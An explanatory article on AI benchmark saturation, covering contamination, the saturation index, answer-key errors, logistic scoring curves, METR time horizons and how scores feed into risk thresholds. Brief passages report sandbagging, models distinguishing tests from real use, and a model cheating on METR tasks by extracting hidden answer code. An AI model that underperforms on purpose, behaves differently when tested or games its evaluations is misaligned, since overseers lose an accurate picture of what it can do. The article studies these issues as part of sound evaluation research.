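# Benchmark saturation and how researchers judge AI progress and risk

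## What is a benchmark, and what do researchers infer from it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Every model gets the same questions, and its score is usually the percentage it answers correctly. On many benchmarks, the best models often score near the top within a year or two of the benchmark's release, so their scores no longer show which model is better. Researchers call this saturation. People disagree about whether a long run of such successes makes those who build and assess AI too confident, and the answer depends partly on how much anyone can infer from a score.

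Benchmark results have both lowered and raised enthusiasm for AI. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods. This result helped bring on an "AI winter", about 25 years of thin funding and waning interest. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, and the deep learning boom followed.

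### The parts of a benchmark

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the classic recipe for a benchmark: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, rank the models on the test set, and let their builders compete. The public ranking is called the leaderboard. Leaderboards matter a great deal to careers because machine learning has what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls an "iron rule": a new method is justified largely by beating the best existing score.

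A well-known example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four possible answers. An easy question of this kind asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends would choose 75. A program checks which of the four answer letters the model rates as most probable, and the score is the share of questions where that letter is right. Random guessing scores about 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, scored 43.9%.

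That score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human baselines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, scored 34.5%. The team estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using top test-takers' marks on the real exams and educated guesses where marks were unavailable. GPT-3 therefore scored above the first baseline but only about half the second. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline, which MMLU's expert figure would not meet: a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the model with the same instructions, answer format and tools.

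### From a score to a judgement of risk

Researchers care about a model's answers to multiple-choice questions mainly for what they can infer from them. They take a score as a sign that the model has some ability, and growing abilities from one model to the next as a sign of how fast AI is progressing. They then use that pace to help judge how much harm AI could do and how soon. Each of these estimates can be too high or too low.

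Inferring an ability from a benchmark score depends on the test's construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) made the same complaint about the field's most famous tests. They compared them to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world, but whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Researchers had treated top scores on ImageNet, or on the language benchmark GLUE, as steps towards general intelligence, although each test covers only a limited set of examples. This is a good argument against drawing broad conclusions about intelligence from a score,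 but a much weaker one against drawing narrower conclusions, and the paper does not deny that benchmarks are useful.

Even a modest reading of a benchmark score fails if the model has seen the answers, because the score then partly reflects memory. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in a model's training data, is hard to avoid because models learn from enormous quantities of web text and test designers often draw on the same web. Students collected the MMLU questions, for example, from free online sources. *The Automated Understudy*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, cites a case from February 2026. OpenAI had examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software bugs, and found that every frontier model it tested (frontier models are the most capable at a given time) could reproduce the original human-written repair,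 or exact wording from the problem statement, for certain tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a problem and its answer from only the task's ID number.

Scores can also understate what a model can do. In a log entry from October 2024, the AI company Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability on a test, perhaps to avoid restrictions, which is called sandbagging. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. There is no reason to expect these errors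 to cancel out the score inflation caused by contamination.

Researchers also infer the pace of progress from benchmarks, but the apparent pace depends on the test. On MMLU, the three smaller sizes of GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about what random guessing would score, while the largest scored 43.9%. On easier benchmarks, scores rose much more smoothly with model size. These were sizes of one model, not successive generations, but the same problem affects comparisons over time. A test that is too hard shows no progress and then a sudden jump, while one that is too easy hides further progress because models already score near the maximum.

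METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tries to get around this with a measure that does not stop at 100%. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Notes from the Circus reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, so the slope of a trend line ending at this model would depend heavily on which figure was used.

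The largest inference is from ability to risk. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and a benchmark measures neither. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to link benchmark results to risk for one kind of crime. In their scenario, criminals use targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company, install malware, and steal data or money. The researchers divided this scenario into six components: the number of groups that would try, the number of attempts each would make per year, the chance of success at each of three stages, and the damage per attack. They then asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance of success at the malware stage alone from results on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, each with the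 fastest human team's solving time.

The experts went through five puzzles of rising difficulty, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they estimated how likely the criminals would be to succeed in creating the malware if that were the hardest puzzle the AI could solve. The team took its estimate of 25% without AI from professional forecasters. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that saturated Cybench.

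The percentages deserve little weight because only seven experts answered every question, the team discarded two people's answers for misreading the task, and the estimates varied widely. The structure is more instructive. Even a perfect score on Cybench informed only one of the six components, and the experts estimated that component assuming the criminals had already gained access to the company's systems and bypassed the model's safeguards.

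Overrating a model's ability is a different mistake from underrating its danger. Someone who takes a contaminated score at face value will think the model is more capable than it is, and will probably overestimate its danger too. People underrate danger when they miss an ability the model has, or when they recognize the ability but put too much trust in whatever is supposed to prevent the harm. A momentum effect, in which a run of successes raises expectations beyond what the evidence warrants, could make researchers complacent, but it could just as easily make them too alarmed, so evidence that people expect too much of AI doesn't by itself show that they fear it too little.

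### Thresholds and rule-outs

A risk assessment is a developer's or reviewer's written judgement of how likely a model is to cause serious harm. The large AI companies organise their assessments around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards or analyse the model more fully.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (defined as within a factor of five). The company also counts the threshold as met if overall AI progress speeds up to double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Doubling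 the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. Because the safety rule depends on a judgement about the pace of progress, anything that distorts that judgement also distorts how the rule is applied.

When a model is below a capability threshold, a company can rely on a rule-out, which is an argument that the model is safe in some respect because it lacks a dangerous ability. Benchmarks support this argument well as long as models fail them. If a model cannot solve even simplified hacking puzzles after a serious effort to draw out its best work, it is unlikely to break into a bank. A model that solves every puzzle may or may not be able to break into a bank, so the company can no longer use the puzzles to rule out the danger, but it hasn't shown that the danger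 exists.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after strong preliminary results, it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level in computer security. It did not announce that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reserves the label for abilities that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm. In computer security, one way for a model to qualify is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

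### Calibration and overconfidence

When tests can no longer settle such questions, people have to use judgement, which researchers can score for calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. Calibration can also be measured in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence in its answers differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

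The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. One forecast is little evidence, so researchers average the scores from many forecasts.

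Squaring the errors penalizes overconfidence. Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who says 70% each time will average a score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who says 90% will average 0.25, the same as one who always says 50%, even though the 90% forecaster correctly judged each event more likely than not. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because if half of all events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

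False certainty is only one of the things that people mean by overconfidence. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the research literature into three:

- **Overestimation** is rating one's own performance too highly. A student thinks she got five quiz questions right and got three.
- **Overplacement** is rating oneself too highly against others. She thinks she came top, and half the class beat her.
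- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, and repeat this with many such questions, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to limited information rather than vanity. A person who expected to score 5 out of 10 and has only a rough sense of how the quiz went will guess a score between 5 and her true score, perhaps 7 if she scored 9, or 3 if she scored 1. She knows even less about how other people did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5.

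Overprecision is more persistent than the other two forms of overconfidence, and a forecaster can be overprecise while expecting too little of AI. For example, a forecaster who is 90% sure that no model will pass 50% on some benchmark within a year, and then sees one reach 70%, has both underestimated AI and been overconfident.

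## When is a benchmark saturated, and what causes it?

People often call a benchmark saturated when the top score gets close to 100%, but the field has had no agreed definition. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose one with two conditions. The best models' scores must be so close together that chance could explain the differences, and they must be near the highest score achievable in practice. A benchmark that meets only the first condition has stagnated, and stagnation can end. Scores might bunch at 40% because all current models share a weakness, then spread out again when a new kind of model overcomes it. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for the paper, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example.

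This definition does not depend on human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ clearly from one another. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler rule, under which a benchmark is saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, 27 of the benchmarks it covers were saturated and 25 were not. But the rule can count a benchmark as saturated when it still separates the top models well, for example when the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 80%.

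### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. They start with the standard error, which is the typical amount by which a score would change if the test's designers had happened to pick other questions of the same kind. For a score s, written as a fraction:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / m )

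In the textbook formula, m is the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root instead, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. They then combine the standard errors of the two scores, divide the gap by the result, and convert the ratio to a scale from 0 to 1:

SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and it drops quickly as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" at an index of 0.7 or more and "very high" at 0.9 or more. An index of 0.7 means the gap is about 0.6 standard errors.

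Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. The standard errors of these scores are about 2.7 and 3.0 percentage points, which combine to 4.0. The 2-point gap is therefore about half the combined standard error, and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 80% instead, the gap would be about 2.5 combined standard errors and the index would be 0.002.

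The first of these results depends heavily on the square root:

| Effective number of questions | Index for 92% and 90% | Index for 92% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (test size ignored) | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| 100 (square root, the default) | 0.78 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 (full test size) | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With the full test size, the 2-point gap is nearly five standard errors, and an ordinary significance test would easily separate the two models. Akhtar and colleagues shrink the test size in their calculation because the tests in their sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with full sizes the largest ones would hardly ever look saturated. But the square root is a convention, and other choices would be about as defensible.

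They checked how much such choices matter. When they used the full test size, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed (the rank correlation with the default was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label out of five. Ignoring test size gave a correlation of 0.88, with 23% keeping their label. Comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth gave a correlation of 0.92, with 48% keeping their label. So the index is fairly good for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but poor for counting how many are saturated. The paper points out that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label, but even a move that small changes the count if it crosses the line at 0.7.

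A better reason to assume extra uncertainty is that the choice of questions isn't the only source of error. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that the benchmark had accepted from the median agent. This rate varied by about 2 points between agents, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The textbook standard error doesn't account for such grading mistakes, which supports using a larger figure, though not the square root in particular.

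Another weakness of the index is that it measures only the first of the two conditions. Akhtar and colleagues take the highest score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, has an index of 0.92. The paper describes LiveBench as a case of stagnation, but by the index it is more saturated than Math-500.

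### Which benchmarks saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from AI companies' own reports. Of these, 29 scored 0.7 or more, including 14 that scored at least 0.9. The top models therefore had similar scores on about half of the benchmarks, but they had not necessarily mastered them.

The team then looked for properties associated with saturation. When it analysed them together, a benchmark's age and the size of its test were the most consistent predictors. Age alone had a small effect that was not statistically significant: 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to a test that stays the same. That is plausible, but people wrote the older benchmarks to challenge weaker models, so today's models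 might cluster near the top even without such tuning. The study can't separate these explanations, and Akhtar and colleagues say they have not identified the cause.

The finding about test size partly follows from the formula. If the scores stay at 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 for a test with 100 questions, 0.78 for 10,000 and 0.09 for a million. Larger tests measure small differences more precisely, so the advice to use more questions is sound. But the correlation adds little evidence for it.

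Several popular safeguards made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. The slides therefore go too far when they call the protective effect of private tests a busted myth. The evidence on answer format is stronger, because the 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed options, and the two groups were of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49.

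In the data, expert curation is the most promising safeguard against saturation. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and several remained unsaturated after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, though they were also older. Experts may write harder questions, with fewer superficial patterns for a model to exploit.

### Why steady progress looks like a leap and then a plateau

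Even if a model's ability grows at a constant rate, its score on a benchmark will not. Researchers often describe the relation with a logistic curve, an idea from the theory of exam design:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. If the slope is 1 and ability rises one unit at a time from 3 units below the difficulty to 3 units above it, the scores are about 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The gain per step grows from about 7 points to 23, then shrinks back to 7, and the next step would add only 3. The same steady rise in ability would therefore look like a sudden leap to someone who started watching at 12%, but like a stall to someone who started at 88%.

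*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) fitted curves of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many models had taken several of the same tests, so the paper could place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. The ability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, although the fit used no dates. At that rate, the best models' scores would take about 11 years to rise from 5% to 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and about two years on one with a slope of 5.

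The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, a model that can solve one can soon solve most, so the curve is steep. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes an index based on this method, notes that benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for designers. Questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. The only way to improve both range and precision is to add questions.

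Some caution about the straight line is warranted because ability has no natural unit and the logistic formula sets its scale. Ho and colleagues also reduce each model to a single number, which they admit is a simplification. But their estimates correlate well with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a measure from outside their data (R² = 0.85). A steady rise in estimated ability therefore corresponds to a steady doubling in the length of tasks models can complete, so the trend is probably not just a product of the formula.

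Scores can also flatten in the middle of the range if a benchmark has no questions at the level where models are improving. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of each question in 25 benchmarks and placed the questions on a scale from 0 to 1. In 10 of the benchmarks, the questions would have to move by at least a tenth of the scale, on average, to be evenly spread. They also proved that if a model improves only within a gap between questions, its score may not change, however many times anyone runs the test. Adding just three rewritten questions to a benchmark shrank its three largest gaps by 21–39% in total.

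### Running out of useful questions

Saturation usually begins well before the top score gets near 100%, because the easier questions stop separating models first. If two models are one unit of ability apart, the logistic curve gives them a 50% and a 73% chance of success on a question whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability. On a question four units easier, their chances are 98% and 99%, so it would take thousands of such questions to tell them apart.

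Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build an economic model on this point. They write a question's power to distinguish the best models as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of frontier models, and z is the extent of contamination, from 0 to 1. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals ability and falls away on both sides, so questions that every model fails are as useless as questions that every model passes. As ability rises, the remaining signal moves to a shrinking group of hard questions. Contamination speeds this up, because easy questions are more likely to appear in training data.

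Much of this follows from the assumptions, but there is evidence that questions do stop separating models in practice. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models from five companies on 23,250 questions about images, and nearly half of the questions no longer distinguished between the models. Such a benchmark can still rank models using its other questions, but its effective size is much smaller than its total number of questions.

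Esposito and Zhang also argue that hard questions get increasingly expensive to replace, since few experts can write them. They cite pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and evaluate AI. The premium over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The data show that difficult expert work costs more, but they don't measure the cost of writing benchmark questions or how quickly that cost rises.

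### When the answer key is wrong

Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest score that a good model can reach. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score 96%. An observer who assumes the highest possible score is 100% may then conclude that models still make mistakes on simple problems, or that progress has stopped, when the remaining errors are in the answer key.

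Such errors matter most when scores are close to the maximum. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of mislabelled or badly written questions was larger than the error rate developers reported for frontier models. The models must therefore have given the expected answer to some of the flawed questions. They may have guessed what the question's writer meant or seen the answer key.

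Faulty questions are also more common among those that no model solves, so they make up a growing share of what remains as models solve the easier ones. In *MMGist*, all 12 models failed 695 of the questions, and a manual check found defects in 27.8% of those. The paper cites an earlier audit of ten major benchmarks that found label errors in only 3.3% of questions on average. This complicates the argument that the signal moves to the hardest questions, since some only look hard because the answer key is wrong.

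One way to find faulty questions is to look for those that strong models fail more often than weak ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that under a standard logistic model, success on any valid question should not be negatively correlated with the total score, so a question that breaks this pattern deserves a manual check. But corrections don't always reach later benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K had reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants, because the designers had assumed the original answers were correct.

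Other tasks have a low ceiling because they have no single right answer. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the saturation index to different types of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated too. Majumdar argues that what counts as good writing depends partly on the reader, and that no model can get this information from the prompt. This explanation fits the data, but so would unreliable grading or a weakness in current models that later ones will overcome.

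### When the scoring rule hides the difference

A benchmark can also saturate because its scoring rule discards information. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns more points. Using the official scores, Dong and colleagues could divide the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. They rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with a pass meaning that a run matched the median human contestant. This put all ten models in one group and raised a version of the saturation index from 0.07 to 1.00, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant.

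Raising the pass mark shifts the problem from the newest models to earlier ones. When the team set the mark at the level of the contest winner, the newest models separated into two groups, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest. Awarding points for how far a model exceeds the reference worked better, because it kept a wide range of abilities on one scale. But it didn't help on benchmarks that still separated the top models, and many tasks have no natural quantity to score. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, only 18 compare a quantity such as running time with a threshold.

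When a benchmark score can't be improved, the record of how a model reached its answer may still be useful. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of correct solutions to questions that the best earlier models had all solved. These comparisons helped predict how new models would do on harder questions, with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only scores. The baseline was weak because it assumed that every new model was as able as the average model of the previous half-year. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, when the researchers calibrated it on earlier models.

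### When saturation is good news

Saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task. If a benchmark tests a clearly defined ability, covers it well and has a reliable answer key, mastery should produce scores bunched near the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues make this point themselves and describe saturation as neutral. For example, once all models get everything right on a test of adding three-digit numbers, there is no need to make the test harder.

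It is hard to know whether a benchmark meets those conditions. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 40 had documented quality problems, such as contamination, wrong answers or ambiguous questions. Some of these problems are minor, but because of them a high score is often not enough to establish mastery. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because people may wrongly believe that a question about a model's abilities has been settled.

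## How quickly have AI benchmarks been saturated?

A common complaint is that models saturate benchmarks faster than people can write new ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes benchmarks as saturated almost as soon as they appear, and then replaced by harder ones on different scales. The histories of ten well-known benchmarks partly support this. Those released in 2024 and 2025 lasted between 11 and 18 months, but GLUE, released in 2018, lasted only 14.

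| Benchmark | Released | Best early score | Score near the ceiling | Months from release | Log-odds gained per year | Harder successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet competition | 2010 | 71.8% | 96.4% (December 2015) | about 60 | 0.5 | none |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70 | 88 (June 2019) | 14 | 1.0 | SuperGLUE |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 72 | 90 (January 2021) | 20 | 0.8 | MMLU, in practice |
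| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (mid-2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | 61 | 0.7 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 89% (May 2024) | 44 | 0.6 | Humanity's Last Exam |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | 95% (September 2024) | 42 | 1.6 | FrontierMath |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 92% (November 2025) | 24 | 1.4 | Humanity's Last Exam |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 81% (November 2025) | 15 | 1.7 | SWE-bench Pro |
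| Cybench | August 2024 | 18% | almost 100% (February 2026) | 18 | not comparable | none |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% | 85% (February 2026) | 11 | over 5 | ARC-AGI-3 |

MATH consists of contest problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. "Near the ceiling" means something slightly different in each row. GLUE and SuperGLUE average the results of several language tasks, and their dates show when a model passed the human baseline. An ImageNet answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. On Cybench, the model had 30 attempts at each puzzle and needed to succeed only once. The ARC-AGI-1 record took far more computing power than the contest rules allowed. SWE-bench Verified counts as near the ceiling at 81% because some of its tasks are flawed, which puts its real ceiling below 100%.

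MMLU is a typical example of a saturated benchmark. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the best score rose from 86.4% in 2023 (GPT-4) to 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. Anyone who followed only MMLU after GPT-4 would have seen a gain of less than 4 points in two years and might have concluded that progress had stalled. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (August 2025), the length of software tasks that the best models could complete, as measured by METR, rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours.

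Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, later co-wrote a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and the best score had reached 44.7% by April 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best score rose from below 2% in November 2024 to about 40% in December 2025. Neither of these later scores was near the test's ceiling.

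### Are benchmarks dying faster?

Lifetimes alone are a poor guide, because the tests started at very different levels. GLUE's first models were already at 70, less than 20 points short of the human baseline. MATH lasted three times as long, but it began at 7%. The logistic curve from the previous section offers a rough way to allow for this. Taking the log-odds of a score s,

log-odds = ln( s / (1 − s) )

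undoes the curve, so that a steady rise in ability becomes a steady rise in log-odds. Going from 70% to 88% is a gain of 1.1, while going from 7% to 95% is a gain of 5.5. Models therefore covered almost five times the distance on MATH in three times the time.

The complaint seems better founded on this scale than when judged by the lifetimes. Scores on the five benchmarks released up to 2020 rose by 0.5 to 1.0 a year, while scores on the later ones with comparable figures rose by at least 1.4 a year. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 1.3 a year up to April 2026, close to the later group's rate, even though the benchmark was far from saturated.

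But the speed on this scale is the growth in ability multiplied by the slope of the benchmark's curve, and slopes differ between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated that ability rose by about 0.55 units a year throughout their data. At that constant rate, slopes between about 1 and 3 would produce every figure in the table except ARC-AGI-2's, which would need a slope of around 10. Newer benchmarks might simply have steeper curves, perhaps because their designers select only questions that current models fail, which leaves questions of similar difficulty.

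The sample is also biased toward benchmarks that saturated quickly. By 2026, a benchmark released in 2024 has a known time to saturation only if it saturated within about two years. Those that will last five years are still in use, so their times are not yet known. Recent benchmarks would therefore seem to saturate quickly even if the pace had not changed. Correcting for this would require selecting a set of benchmarks at release, tracking all of them, and counting those that have not saturated as well as those that have.

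Focusing on well-known tests adds a second bias. A test becomes well known partly because companies report it, and they have more reason to report tests on which their new model beats the old one. Broader samples contain many more unsaturated tests. Nearly half of the benchmarks in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* were unsaturated, as were nearly half of those over five years old in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, although that study also drew mainly on company reports. Some of these tests may have stayed unsaturated for years because nobody was trying to beat them.

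ARC-AGI-1 lasted for years even though prize contests kept people working on it. It came out in 2019, and the best contest entry in 2020 solved only about 20% of its puzzles. Progress stayed slow until reasoning models arrived, and then the record reached 87.5% at the end of 2024. The first scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, were much lower, in single digits, but it lasted less than a year. MATH also started in single digits and lasted almost four times as long, so a low first score evidently doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last.

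Famous benchmarks have been saturated faster since about 2021, even after a rough adjustment for their initial difficulty, but it is unknown whether this is true of benchmarks in general. A single scale covering both weak and strong models would better test whether progress itself has sped up, and METR built its time horizon metric for that purpose.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

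The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is the same curve as before, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

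80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours if β is 1, but about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

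Lee's figures on this scale rise from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A percentage score could not cover that range. The set of tasks still limits how high the scale can measure, even though the formula has no upper limit.

### The ceiling arrives

METR anticipated this and enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. It more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

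The new tasks also changed the measured pace of progress, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days with either suite. Both suites therefore show progress speeding up after 2023, though by different amounts. This is better evidence of acceleration than the table of lifetimes.

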